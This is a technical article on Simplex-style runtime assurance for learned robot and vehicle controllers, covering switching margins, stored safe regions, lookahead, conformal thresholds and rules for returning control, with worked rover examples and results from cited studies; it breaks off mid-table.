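*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated rover that drives through a field of obstacles. Its switching rule is simple enough to work through by hand. The rover is a disc 0.2 metres wide with 32 distance sensors around its edge. It has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s². The fallback starts by braking and must stop the rover at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle.

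In each cycle of 0.1 seconds, the monitor simulates the proposed command for one step. It switches to the fallback if the smallest sensor reading would then be less than

0.2 + 0.01 + v²/(2 × 1.6) = 0.21 + v²/3.2 metres,

where v is the rover's speed. The 0.01 metres allow for obstacles that stick out into the blind spot between two sensors. The table assumes that the readings start at the rover's edge and that it drives along the middle of the gap, so the gap has to be as wide as the rover plus twice the clearance.

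| Speed | Clearance | Narrowest gap |
|---|---|---|
| At rest | 0.21 m | 0.62 m |
| 0.4 m/s | 0.26 m | 0.72 m |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.41 m | 1.02 m |

Even at very low speed, the rover needs a gap about three times its width, and at full speed it needs five times its width. In a 0.8-metre gap, its speed limit is 0.54 m/s, which falls to 0.36 m/s if the rover is 5 centimetres off centre. A learned controller that steers imprecisely therefore has to drive more slowly.

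Better brakes would help at high speed, but they would not get the rover through a 0.6-metre gap because of the fixed allowance of 0.21 metres on each side. Only a smaller safe distance or better sensor coverage would change that. The formula has no separate term for delay because the monitor checks the predicted result of the actual command. At full speed, a monitor that ignored the command would need to add the 0.08 metres the rover can travel in one cycle, and the narrowest gap the rover could pass through would increase to 1.18 metres.

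The rule uses the smallest reading in any direction, so a wall beside the rover counts the same as one ahead. A rover driving at full speed parallel to a straight wall 0.3 metres away can brake to a stop in 0.2 metres and still be 0.3 metres from the wall. The state is recoverable, but the monitor intervenes because the reading is below 0.41 metres. It would also intervene if the rover were driving directly away from the wall.

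A monitor that checked only the strip of ground the rover would cover while braking, widened by the safe distance, would avoid these interventions. It would protect equally well against stationary obstacles, provided the sensors covered the whole strip. Moving obstacles are harder to handle because one might drive into the rover from the side. Mitsch and colleagues verified a rule that makes the robot responsible only for obstacles it can see and requires it to be able to stop within the area it has seen. The robot may steer away from something close behind it instead of stopping, but the rule depends on anything outside the robot's view keeping clear.

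### Adding up worst cases

A margin that adds up worst cases usually overstates the danger. The robot needs the full 2.42 metres in the first table only if the position and speed errors both make the situation look safer than it is, the robot accelerates fully just after a decision, the brakes then lose a fifth of their strength, and the obstacle heads straight for the robot at top speed. If five independent conditions each occurred 1% of the time, all five would occur together one time in ten billion.

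The result is similar for the group of robots with small disturbances. The monitor allows for an error of 0.64 units in each coordinate, which would occur only if every disturbance took its largest value in the same direction for 12 steps. If the disturbances were independent and equally likely to take any value in their range, the standard deviation of the final error would be about 0.09 units, or about one-seventh of the allowance.

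Removing or reducing any term in the margin weakens the guarantee. The proof covers every combination of conditions within the stated limits, and with a smaller margin, some of those combinations end in a collision. Mitsch and colleagues point out that engineers may use statistical limits instead, such as two standard deviations of a measured error, but they then get a probability of safety rather than a guarantee. If the error follows a normal distribution, it exceeds that limit in the dangerous direction about 2% of the time.

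Calculating that probability is also difficult because the errors are often related. A wet floor can weaken braking and make the wheels slip, which distorts a speed measurement based on their rotation. Rare combinations also have many chances to occur. A monitor that makes ten decisions per second makes 36,000 per hour, so a one-in-a-million coincidence would occur about once every 28 hours. Most of these coincidences are harmless if the robot is far from any obstacle, but a learned controller trained to finish quickly may spend much of its time close to the switching boundary, where the margin matters most.

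Even a small allowance can depend on easily overlooked assumptions. The rover's allowance of 0.01 metres is enough because the simulated obstacles are discs with a radius of at least 0.25 metres and each sensor has a field of view of at least 7.25 degrees. A thin post could go undetected between two sensors.

Engineers can reduce the margin without dropping a term by using limits that match the current situation. The proofs by Mitsch and colleagues hold for any values of the limits, so a robot may use a lower obstacle speed while only slow obstacles are nearby. The guarantee then holds only if no nearby obstacle exceeds that speed. Mitsch and colleagues also describe a monitor that compares the robot's measured motion and surroundings with the model's assumptions and stops the robot if they disagree. But it detects a wrong assumption only after the robot has acted on it, when there may no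 longer be enough room to stop. Limits that are too tight can also cause more interventions. If engineers assume that people nearby move at no more than 1 m/s, the monitor will stop the robot whenever someone walks past faster than that.

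## Setting the switching boundary

Once engineers know which delays and errors the margin must cover, they can set the switching boundary. They should choose the fallback first, because any region they compute is valid only for that fallback. They then choose how the monitor represents the boundary, decide how far ahead it checks, set the threshold for handing over to the fallback, test the result, and adjust it.

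### Formulas, stored sets and checks during operation

Jäger and colleagues sort switching rules into three families, which differ mainly in when the heavy computation takes place.

| Family | Before operation | In each cycle | Why it forbids too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Derive a condition | Evaluate it | Simplified worst-case assumptions |
| Stored set | Compute a region, often for minutes or hours | Look up the predicted state | Simple shapes, or one region for all situations |
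| Check during operation | Verify a small safe set where the fallback can end | Simulate, or compute every reachable state | Approximation errors that grow with the forecast, and checks that run out of time |

Formulas, such as the rover's stopping rule, take the least computation to run. But a formula can permit unsafe states if it leaves out part of how the real controller behaves. *Reachability-Based Safe-Start Regions for Approach to a Tumbling Target* (2026) tested formulas for a spacecraft that must stay within a viewing cone that turns with its target. Of 500 simulated approaches, 134 succeeded, and the formulas accepted 122 of those. They also accepted some approaches that failed. In one group of nine, which started 30 metres from a target tumbling at 4 degrees per second, the formulas accepted seven, but all nine failed. The paper attributes these failures to the flight controller,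 whose behaviour the formulas don't model, and recommends using the formulas only as a first estimate.

Checks during operation only have to consider the current situation, so they can give the learned controller the most freedom, but they may take too long. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues timed the ReachRTA monitor in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023). It took 5 to 11 milliseconds per decision for cruise control, about 185 for one aircraft following another, and 876 for a group of four followers.

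Some methods reduce this work by proving more in advance. According to *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026), monitors that simulate the fallback usually have to recalculate its path and that path's sensitivity to the starting state at every step, and they get only a yes or no as a result. The paper instead proves beforehand how quickly the fallback's paths converge, which also lets the monitor schedule a handover ahead of time.

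### Regions that depend on the situation

A stored set must be valid in every situation where the monitor uses it. Jäger and colleagues study a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path. Its fallback steers towards a point slightly ahead on the path. How far the robot can stray and still recover depends on how the path bends, so a single region for all paths can include only states that are safe on every bend.

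They therefore compute a separate region for each narrow band of curvature. They first find a small ellipse of position and heading errors within which the fallback converges to the path on any bend. They then divide the range of possible errors into cells. For each cell, a program computes a set containing every trajectory the robot could follow over 3.5 seconds. If all these trajectories stay within one metre of the path and lead into the ellipse, the cell becomes part of the region for that band. If not, the program halves the cell and tries again, up to a limit. The computation for one fallback takes about 100 minutes on a laptop.

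During operation, the monitor estimates which bands the path will pass through while the robot recovers. It accepts a state only if that state lies in the regions of all those bands. Leaving out the other bands can only enlarge the accepted region. The monitor can also store regions for several fallbacks and allow a command if any of them could recover the robot.

Jäger and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs for each of three set-ups. They reversed the robot's steering for three seconds in each run to force an intervention.

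| Fallback | Average distance from path at takeover | Average recovery time | Largest distance from path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 1.0 m/s | 0.406 m | 2.82 s | 0.982 m |
| Fast, 1.5 m/s | 0.392 m | 2.34 s | 0.964 m |
| Both available | 0.439 m | 2.46 s | 0.967 m |

With both fallbacks, the robot could stray 12% further on average than with the fast one alone, and it recovered almost as quickly. The slow fallback has the larger region, so it can start a recovery that the fast one finishes. These runs measure the benefit of a second fallback but not the benefit of adapting the region to the bends ahead, because no set-up used a single region for all bends.

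The safety argument is also weak where curvature changes during a recovery, because the program computes each region for one band of curvature at a time. A robot that could recover from a given state on either a left-hand or a right-hand bend may not be able to recover if one bend follows the other. Jäger and colleagues state that their method covers such changes, but the reason they give doesn't rule this case out. Their simulated paths did change curvature at random, however, and no run broke the one-metre limit.

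The guarantee also depends on the robot's estimate of the curvature. Estimating it from many points along the path filters out noise but can miss a sharp bend, which makes the monitor too permissive. With fewer points, the estimate reacts faster, but noise can trigger unnecessary interventions.

### Enlarging the region where the controller needs it

In *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues combine a stored set with checks during operation. The set starts as a small verified region. When a command would take the machine outside it, the monitor predicts the state at the end of the cycle and draws a small box around that state. It then tries to prove that the fallback could keep the machine safe from anywhere in the box. If it succeeds, it adds the box to the region, along with all the states the fallback would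 pass through from there. The learned controller can then use those states without another proof.

These additions are safe because, as Miller and colleagues point out, the union of two recoverable sets is also recoverable. They call a set of states recoverable if it contains no unsafe state and the fallback keeps the system inside it. Designers can therefore grow the region piece by piece without repeating the earlier proofs.

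Maderbacher and colleagues tested the design on a simulated racing car. The car had to stay on the track and, if it drove onto a kerb, get off within two time units. The fallback steered to the middle of the track and stopped. On a desktop computer, the first region took about 20 minutes to compute, a lookup took about 10 milliseconds, and each proof took less than a second. A real car travelling at speed can't wait that long for a proof, but the fallback can take over while the computer works on it. The learned controller then benefits from the proof the next time the car reaches that part of the track.

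Most proofs took place during the first lap. The number then settled at about 40 per lap because the car never returned to exactly the same position. The size of the box also affects how often the fallback takes over.

| Box size | Successful proofs | Fallback takeovers | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2,945 | 123 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 1,329 | 142 | 90% |
| 0.75 | 1,133 | 189 | 86% |
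| 1.0 | 803 | 268 | 75% |

A large box saves work when its proof succeeds, but it is more likely to include a state from which the fallback would fail. If it does, the proof fails for the whole box, and the fallback takes over even if the state the car was about to enter was safe.

Maderbacher and colleagues don't report how much longer the learned controller stayed in command as a result. Each successful proof prevented an immediate takeover, but a takeover would have changed the rest of the lap, so the counts can't be converted into a share of time. The car model was also simple, with instant speed changes and a limited number of headings.

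### How far ahead to look

A monitor can simulate the learned controller, the fallback, or one followed by the other. A common mistake is to simulate only the learned controller and switch when its simulated path leads to a collision.

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at constant speed and can brake at 5 m/s². The monitor predicts the car's motion under the learned controller for the next two seconds and switches to braking if the car would hit the wall in that time. The table does not account for the delay between decisions.

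| Speed | Distance from wall at takeover | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 10 m | 2.5 m | Much too early |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 40 m | Just in time |
| 30 m/s | 60 m | 90 m | Hits the wall at 17 m/s |

The same lookahead is therefore too cautious at low speed and unsafe at high speed. A longer lookahead would fix the last row but make the first one worse. Miller and colleagues use a simple abstract system to show that no fixed lookahead is long enough in general, because the system may always pass the point of no return before the monitor can detect the danger.

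Simulating the fallback from the next cycle onwards avoids this error, but stopping that simulation before the machine reaches a known safe state causes a similar one. If the car is 35 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, a two-second simulation of braking shows no collision, but it ends with the car still moving at 10 m/s and only 5 metres from the wall. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) notes more generally that a fallback's safe behaviour over a limited time doesn't prove that it stays safe afterwards.

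Engineers also have to show that the monitor checks often enough. In *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, Nigam and Talcott (2023) separate this proof from the proof that the system returns to low risk within a set time, and describe a way to generate both automatically.

#### Safe but too strict

Switching at the edge of the recoverable region avoids these collisions but can stop a harmless manoeuvre, such as the swerve round a parked van. At 20 m/s, the car needs 40 metres to stop. To steer round the van, it must move two metres sideways. At a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², this takes about 0.9 seconds, during which the car travels about 18 metres. A learned controller that starts to swerve 25 metres from the van would pass it safely, but a monitor whose fallback can only brake will always intervene at 40 metres.

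Miller and colleagues give an extreme example with three states: a start, a second state and a crash. The learned controller alternates between the first two and never crashes. The fallback can stay at the start, but from the second state it crashes. The monitor therefore never lets the learned controller leave the start. Utilisation is 0%, although 100% would have been safe.

That loss is hard to avoid without trusting the unverified learned controller. Miller and colleagues trained the switching rule by reinforcement learning with a large penalty for unsafe states, which increased utilisation in most of their scenarios. If designers want a guarantee that holds whatever the learned controller does, they can add a second fallback, such as one that swerves.

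#### Using a longer lookahead as a margin

A longer lookahead can also make up for an inaccurate model. Jäger and colleagues' monitor predicts where the proposed command would take the robot and checks whether that state is in the stored region. Looking one cycle (50 milliseconds) ahead was enough in simulations that used the same model as the proofs, but not on the real robot, whose wheels could slip. The table totals their results for three fallback set-ups on circles of three sizes.

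| Lookahead | Interventions | Violations of the one-metre limit | Largest distance from path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The intervention counts aren't directly comparable, because the team injected between 5 and 10 faults at random in each configuration. The largest distances show the effect more clearly. Even if the interventions were independent, seeing no violations in 70 of them would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 4% per intervention, by the rule of three.

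For a later test on an urban route, the team chose a lookahead of 0.6 seconds. A neural network trained to imitate a human driver controlled the robot. Over three runs, the monitor intervened an average of once per run, not counting interventions at the start and end of the route. No intervention lasted longer than 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path.

Engineers who copy this method should also keep the one-cycle check. The published algorithm tests only the state at the end of the forecast, and a long forecast could end in a safe state after passing through an unsafe one. The safety argument depends on the next state being recoverable, because the monitor may have to hand over in the next cycle.

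### Setting the threshold from data

The switching boundary can be defined by a distance, a region of states or a time. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) converts the boundary into the time left before the current safety guarantee expires. The monitor switches to the fallback when that time is no longer than one sampling period. Engineers must prove beforehand that the fallback works from every state in which the switch can happen, and the paper assumes that switching takes no time.

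A threshold based on worst cases is a poor fit for a learned controller that often gets into difficulty but usually recovers. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, studied this on a simulated spacecraft with faulty actuators. The learned controller, which identifies the fault in flight and adapts to it, recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's effect and 94.4% of faults that changed its strength, as long as they were within the range used in training. The fallback, a safe mode that stays on once triggered, could shut out a controller that was about to recover.

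Shojaei sets a recovery deadline, which limits how long the monitor waits for the learned controller to recover. With a deadline set from recorded data and a monitor that accounts for the controller's adaptation, the controller was 94.5% autonomous. The monitor still caught cases where the controller didn't recover.

The deadline comes from split conformal prediction, a method for turning past measurements into a limit on a future one. Engineers record how long the learned controller takes to recover in n separate runs and sort the times from shortest to longest. If they accept a probability α that a new recovery takes longer than the deadline, they choose the time at position

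k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 recorded recoveries and α = 5%, k is 95, so if the 95th shortest recovery took 12 seconds, the deadline is 12 seconds. With fewer than 19 recoveries, k would be larger than n, and the data could not support a 5% deadline. The method doesn't assume any distribution of recovery times, but the new run must come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. The 5% is an average over possible sets of recordings. For any one set of 99, the true rate of recoveries that exceed the deadline is typically within about two percentage points of 5%.

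If the recordings include only successful recoveries, the 5% is the chance of interrupting a recovery that would have succeeded. It doesn't limit the chance of a crash while the monitor waits. The deadline therefore needs to be combined with a hard limit, so that the monitor hands over to the fallback at once if the next state would be outside the recoverable region, however much time is left. A badly chosen deadline then wastes time or interrupts a good recovery, but it doesn't make the system unsafe. The hard limit must remain valid after the fault, and it may not if the fallback uses the same damaged actuators.

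#### When conditions change

A deadline loses its statistical guarantee if operating conditions differ from the recordings. When Shojaei tested faults outside the training range, a retrained controller recovered from only 57% to 67% of them. In the other 33% to 43%, a monitor that waited for the deadline would intervene late. The same change in conditions could also slow successful recoveries past the old deadline, causing unnecessary interventions.

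The monitor can also change the conditions in which the controller operates. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) used recorded prediction errors to set the margin for a cruise controller. In 180 simulated runs, the fallback acted in 1.36% of steps, but only 149 runs were safe. A variant calibrated on whole runs was safe in 170, and its fallback acted in 1.41% of steps, which is 41 more steps out of 90,000. The paper presents this as an experimental result without a guarantee, because a new margin changes how the car drives, which can change the prediction errors.

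A limit that holds in 99% of steps still fails about five times in a run of 500 steps, and one failure may be enough for a collision. *Certify, Then Select* (2026) therefore calibrates on whole runs, recording only the largest forecast error in each, so that the limit applies to the run as a whole. The forecasts are for a moving hazard that ignores the robot, so the same calibration remains valid when the robot's controller changes. It would not remain valid for pedestrians who step aside when the robot approaches. The robot's own prediction error does depend on its controller, but the paper doesn't calibrate it.

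Handing over control whenever the surroundings look unfamiliar would avoid some of these failures, but it would also cause unnecessary interventions. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) uses a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart to argue that unfamiliar inputs don't always make the system fail. Its monitor predicts safety violations directly and keeps learning and recalibrating during operation. Recalibration works best when conditions change gradually, and a monitor that widens its margin only after an error can't prevent the first error.

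### Plotting interventions against violations

Engineers compare thresholds by running the same learned controller at each one, with the same starting states and disturbances. They plot the violation rate against the intervention rate, with one point per threshold. Running the learned controller alone and the fallback alone gives the two ends of the range. A second plot should replace the intervention rate with completion time or task reward. The cruise control study similarly plots safety against how often the filter acts, how much it changes the command and how jerky the drive is.

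Suppose 1,000 runs at each of three margins give these invented results.

| Margin | Runs with an intervention | Violations | Upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 8% | 12 | About 2% |
| 0.4 m | 11% | 0 | 0.3% |
| 0.6 m | 25% | 0 | 0.3% |

The data give no reason to prefer 0.6 metres to 0.4. An engineer might still choose the wider margin because of a hazard the tests left out, such as a wet floor, but should then add that hazard to the tests. The chosen setting also needs a fresh set of runs to rule out a lucky result.

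Changing the threshold moves the system along the curve. A more accurate model or a better fallback can shift the whole curve, giving fewer violations at the same intervention rate. If every acceptably safe setting sacrifices too much performance, engineers have to improve the model or the fallback rather than tune the threshold further.

If a boundary has been proved safe, simulations that satisfy the proof's assumptions should produce no violations at any permitted threshold. A violation points to an error in the code or the proof, and widening the margin could hide that error. Engineers should also test outside the assumptions, for example with weaker brakes than the proof allows, to find out how far the assumptions can fail before the margin is too small.

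### What engineers may tune without losing the proof

The proof still holds after any change that only makes the monitor stricter, because the learned controller is allowed into fewer states and the fallback still works from all of them. Engineers can therefore use data to choose an earlier switching point, as long as the proven boundary remains the outer limit. For the same reason, they can safely tune a recovery deadline if a hard limit backs it up.

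They can also retrain the learned controller and tune anything else that only affects which commands the monitor checks. *Certify, Then Select* proves that its safety result holds for any number of candidate commands and any rule for choosing among those that pass. In the adaptive design from Maderbacher and colleagues, the size of the boxes is also a free choice, because a box joins the region only after a successful proof.

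If limits on sensor errors, disturbances or the speed of obstacles are estimated from data, a proof that relies on them gives only a probability of safety, and only under conditions similar to those in the data. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) combines a worst-case guarantee with a probabilistic one. Its fallback plan provably reaches a safe set within a fixed number of steps, for all disturbances and perception errors within given bounds. But the plan is triggered by a perception-failure alarm calibrated on data, so overall protection also depends on how often the alarm misses a failure.

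Any change to the fallback requires a new proof, even if it seems to be an improvement. A fallback that follows the path faster may recover sooner but from fewer states, as the fast one did in the delivery robot tests. The region stored for the old fallback would then include states from which the new one fails.

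## Giving control back to the learned controller

An intervention lasts until the return condition holds, so this condition largely determines the dwell time. If a robot has to be back near the middle of its path before the learned controller can resume, every intervention lasts as long as the fallback takes to get it there. Even a monitor that rarely intervenes can greatly reduce performance if each intervention lasts minutes.

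Early Simplex systems did not return control automatically after an intervention. Phan and colleagues describe how, when a controller issued an unrecoverable command, the monitor disabled the controller until a person re-enabled it. This makes sense when such a command points to a software fault that someone should investigate. But a learned controller may work well apart from an occasional error. If the fallback only brakes and control does not return automatically, a single unnecessary intervention ends the mission.

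Returning control to the learned controller automatically doesn't weaken the safety guarantee, as long as the monitor checks the first command after the return like any other. A poor return condition reduces performance, either because control switches too often or because the fallback controller stays in control too long. Engineers can therefore tune the condition in simulation without a new proof.

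### Rules for an automatic return

The most permissive rule returns control as soon as the monitor would accept the learned controller's next command. Most designs add conditions so that the monitor does not intervene again immediately. In the table, x is the current state and π(x) is the command the learned controller would issue there. A switching state is one where the monitor would override that command.

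| Rule | Control returns if | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | d(x, y) > ε for every switching state y | The distance d reflects how soon the machine could reach y |
| Simulation | none of x₀, x₁, …, x_T is a switching state, where x₀ = x and xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, π(xₖ)) | The model f is accurate, and the learned controller can run inside it |
| Any controller | Reach(x, 2Δ) ⊆ S | Engineers know the limits of what any command can do in two monitor periods |
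| Recheck every cycle | the newest plan, which starts with π(x), is permanently safe | The planner and the check finish in time |

Phan and colleagues propose the distance and simulation rules. Their printed distance formula uses the farthest switching state, but their explanation only makes sense for the nearest. They use the simulation rule with T = 10 for a pendulum and for an artificial pancreas, which controls a patient's blood glucose. This rule can return control to the learned controller even near the switching boundary, if that controller is about to steer away from it. The rule is harder to apply to a controller that works from camera images, because the simulation has to generate those images too. If disturbances are random, a single simulated path isn't enough, and checking all the likely ones may take too much computation.

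The third rule comes from SOTER, a framework for programming safe robots that Desai and colleagues published in 2019. Reach(x, 2Δ) is the set of states the machine could enter within two monitor periods of length Δ under any commands, and S is the set of safe states. The rule needs no model of the learned controller, but Phan and colleagues point out that this makes it more conservative, since it guards against commands the controller would never issue.

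Mehmood and colleagues' black-box design has no separate return condition. Its monitor considers a new plan in every cycle, so an intervention can end after one cycle. They tested this with 12 simulated robots that had to cross a circle to the opposite side. The monitor rejected the new plan 10 times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required 1.7. Mehmood and colleagues didn't repeat the test with a stricter return rule, so we don't know from it whether a stricter rule would have led to fewer rejections.

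Another option is to estimate the time left before the next intervention. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses a function h(x) that becomes negative when the state crosses the boundary. Control returns if

h(x) ≥ m × η × |ḣ(x)|,

where η is the length of a control cycle and ḣ is the rate at which h changes. At the current rate, the state would then take at least m cycles to reach the boundary. The rule also requires every state variable to stay within its limits for m cycles, whatever the commands. The rate can change as soon as the learned controller takes over, however. For a machine that has stopped, ḣ is zero and the inequality holds right up to the boundary. The paper notes that using the fastest possible rate would guarantee the m cycles, but might keep the fallback in command longer than desired.

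### What the rover's return margin prevents

Phan and colleagues' rover shows why a separate condition for returning control is useful. Its monitor intervenes if the smallest sensor reading would fall below 0.21 + v²/3.2 metres. Suppose the rover has braked to a stop 0.26 metres from a wall, and the learned controller keeps commanding full acceleration towards it. The table shows what would happen if control returned whenever the monitor could accept the next command.

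| Cycle | Controller in command | Speed afterwards | Distance from wall | Distance required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned | 0.16 m/s | 0.252 m | 0.218 m |
| 2 | Fallback | 0 | 0.244 m | 0.210 m |
| 3 | Learned | 0.16 m/s | 0.236 m | 0.218 m |
| 4 | Fallback | 0 | 0.228 m | 0.210 m |
| 5 | Learned | 0.16 m/s | 0.220 m | 0.218 m |
| 6 | Fallback | 0 | 0.212 m | 0.210 m |

Control switches between the learned controller and the backup in every cycle for 0.6 seconds, while the rover jerks forward by less than 5 centimetres. The rover stays safe throughout, but this switching, called chattering, achieves nothing and wears out the motors and brakes.

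The actual design returns control only if the smallest reading is at least

0.41 + m × 0.8 × 0.1 metres.

The switching threshold is 0.41 metres at the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, and each cycle lasts 0.1 seconds. With m = 5, control returns to the learned controller at 0.81 metres. This is 0.40 metres above the threshold, the distance the rover covers in five cycles at top speed. The learned controller therefore stays in command for at least half a second, even if it drives straight at the nearest obstacle.

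### What the margin costs in a narrow passage

A rover 0.2 metres wide has 0.81 metres of clearance on both sides only if the passage is at least 1.82 metres wide. The learned controller is allowed to drive through a 1.02-metre gap at full speed, so it can enter passages between 1.02 and 1.82 metres wide but can't regain control inside them after an intervention.

In a passage 1.5 metres wide, for example, the rover has at most 0.65 metres of clearance on each side. If the learned controller lets the rover drift towards a wall and triggers an intervention, the fallback stays in control until the rover leaves the passage. This fallback stops the rover, picks a safe direction at random and drives until the rover regains enough clearance or has to stop again. It has no information about the target's location, so the rover may wander for a long time or leave by the wrong end. A fallback that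 only braked would leave the rover in the passage permanently.

The rule is stricter than necessary for a stopped rover, because it assumes top speed from the start. From rest, the rover needs half a second to reach top speed and covers only 0.2 metres in that time. A rule that used the rover's current speed could give the same half-second guarantee with 0.61 metres of clearance, which is available in passages 1.42 metres wide.

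Changing m has a large effect on where control can return.

| m | Guaranteed time in command | Clearance needed | Narrowest passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 0.49 m | 1.18 m |
| 2 | 0.2 s | 0.57 m | 1.34 m |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.82 m |
| 10 | 1.0 s | 1.21 m | 2.62 m |
| 20 | 2.0 s | 2.01 m | None |

With m = 20, control would never return anywhere, because the sensors have a range of only 2 metres.

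Phan and colleagues state that their systems' behaviour was not very sensitive to the exact values of T and ε, but they publish no results for other values. The claim is plausible for the rover's test area, where the 12 round obstacles probably left enough open ground that the rover seldom had to go far to find 0.81 metres of clearance. The claim would not hold in the 1.5-metre passage, where control can return with m = 2 but not with m = 5. The learned controller also retrained during interventions, which made it less likely to repeat an error and may have hidden the effect of a poor setting.

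Even in that open area, the fallback was in command for a long time in the runs where it intervened. It took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and was in command for 70,974 cycles, an average of 15.6 seconds per affected run. Runs of the initially trained controller without the fallback lasted 13.9 seconds on average, including those that ended early or timed out. The published totals don't show whether a typical affected run had one long intervention or several short ones.

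### Minimum dwell times

A hysteresis band, the gap between the switching threshold and the return threshold, limits how often control can switch because the machine needs time to cross it. If the band is w wide and the machine crosses it at a speed of at most r, the time between a return and the next intervention is at least w/r. For the rover, this is 0.40/0.8 = 0.5 seconds. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a band guarantees a minimum time between switches if the system stays within a bounded set of states. *Uniting Control for Finite Time Stabilization of Nonlinear Detectable Systems* (2013) warns that a band may not prevent rapid switching without such a bound, and adds a minimum dwell time. Sensor noise can also cause rapid switching if the band is narrow, because a measured distance can jump across it while the machine stands still.

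A minimum dwell time keeps the fallback in control for a fixed period, however quickly the machine recovers. It must apply only to the fallback, because if the learned controller also had a guaranteed minimum time in control, the monitor might have to allow a command from which the fallback could not recover the machine. The rover's half-second guarantee avoids this problem because it comes from the extra distance, and the monitor can still intervene at any time.

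In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) set a minimum dwell time in the fallback controller for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. They simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths and measured how long the robot took to settle within 0.1 metres of the path. The longest settling time from any state inside the switching boundary was 12.45 seconds, which they used as the minimum for every intervention. At the fallback's top speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot travels about 6.2 metres in that time.

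They then compared average speeds on two simulated tracks, a gentle curve and a 70-metre route with sharp corners.

| Track | Learned controller alone | With the monitor | Fallback alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle curve | 0.544 m/s | 0.543 m/s | 0.498 m/s |
| Sharp corners | 0.730 m/s | 0.492 m/s | 0.490 m/s |

The monitor barely slowed the robot on the gentle curve, but on the track with corners it reduced the average speed by a third, to about the speed of the fallback alone. Some loss was unavoidable, because without the monitor the robot strayed up to 1.375 metres from the path. Jäger and colleagues attribute the loss to the long dwell time and an overly small recoverable region. They don't report the number of switches or test the two causes separately. Repeating the runs with a shorter dwell time and the same region would show how much the dwell time contributed.

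They suggest an average dwell time as an alternative, which allows some short interventions as long as the average is long enough. Their 2026 design for a similar robot instead drops the fixed time and checks whether the robot has actually recovered. Jäger and colleagues return control when

V(x) ≤ αc, with 0 < α < 1.

V(x) combines the errors in position and heading into one number, which falls as the fallback steers the robot back. The condition V(x) ≤ c defines the small ellipse of errors within which the fallback converges on any bend. Multiplying c by α shrinks the ellipse, which adds a hysteresis band. With α = 0.5, each axis of the ellipse is about 29% shorter.

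The paper argues that minimum dwell times are unnecessary because switching inside the ellipse can't make the robot unstable. But its proof covers only the fallback, and a learned controller might steer straight out of the ellipse. The robot remains safe because the monitor checks the next command. Chattering is unlikely because the monitor intervenes at the edge of the recoverable region, which is much larger than the ellipse, and the robot needs time to get there.

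### When the learned controller repeats its error

Even without chattering, the system can get stuck in a slower loop. If the fallback returns the machine to a state much like the one before it intervened, the learned controller will probably issue the same commands again. Suppose the rover's target is behind a wall and the learned controller drives straight towards the target. The fallback stops the rover and drives it away until it has 0.81 metres of clearance. The learned controller then turns back towards the wall, and the cycle repeats every few seconds until the run times out.

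A wider band only makes each round of the loop longer. Simulating the learned controller ahead prevents the return of control if the error would recur within T cycles, but it misses errors that take longer to recur. Such loops can be detected from the number of interventions in each run and where each one began, but not from the intervention rate per run.

The loop ends only if something changes before the next attempt. The rover's fallback picks its direction at random, so the learned controller may resume from a place with a clear route. Engineers can also limit how many times control returns to the learned controller. After three interventions in a minute, for example, the fallback could stay in command until a person has checked the system, as in early Simplex designs. This limits the performance lost to an isolated error and keeps a broken controller from retrying indefinitely.

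The return condition should also match the cause of the intervention. If the monitor took over because something blocked a camera, the distance to the nearest obstacle does not indicate whether the camera is clear again.

### Planning the return in a driving simulator

In *Dynamic Simplex*, Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) treat the return to the learned controller as a planning problem. They used the CARLA driving simulator, where the learned controller steers using camera images and CARLA's autopilot is the fallback. The system re-evaluates which controller should drive whenever the road, weather or traffic changes, a component fails, or an alarm starts or stops.

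To decide whether to hand over to the fallback, the monitor gives each controller a score,

expected speed − likelihood of collision,

with speed scaled to be comparable with the likelihood. A neural network estimates both terms. Luo and colleagues trained it on data from 111,800 simulations with each controller. The fallback takes over if its score is higher.

To decide whether to return control to the learned controller, a planner simulates possible futures over the next three stretches of road, including changes in weather, traffic and camera faults. It runs 500 simulations per decision using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of decisions and spends more time on the promising ones. The planner also subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of switches so far. The penalty doesn't apply to handovers to the fallback, so it can't discourage a necessary intervention.

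Luo and colleagues compared this planned return with two simpler systems, one that never returned control and one that returned it as soon as the learned controller had the higher score, with no separate return condition. Each system drove each of four tracks 30 times. The table shows median travel times without camera faults, with the number of unfinished runs in brackets.

| Track | No return | Immediate return | Planned return | Returns per run, immediate | Returns per run, planned |
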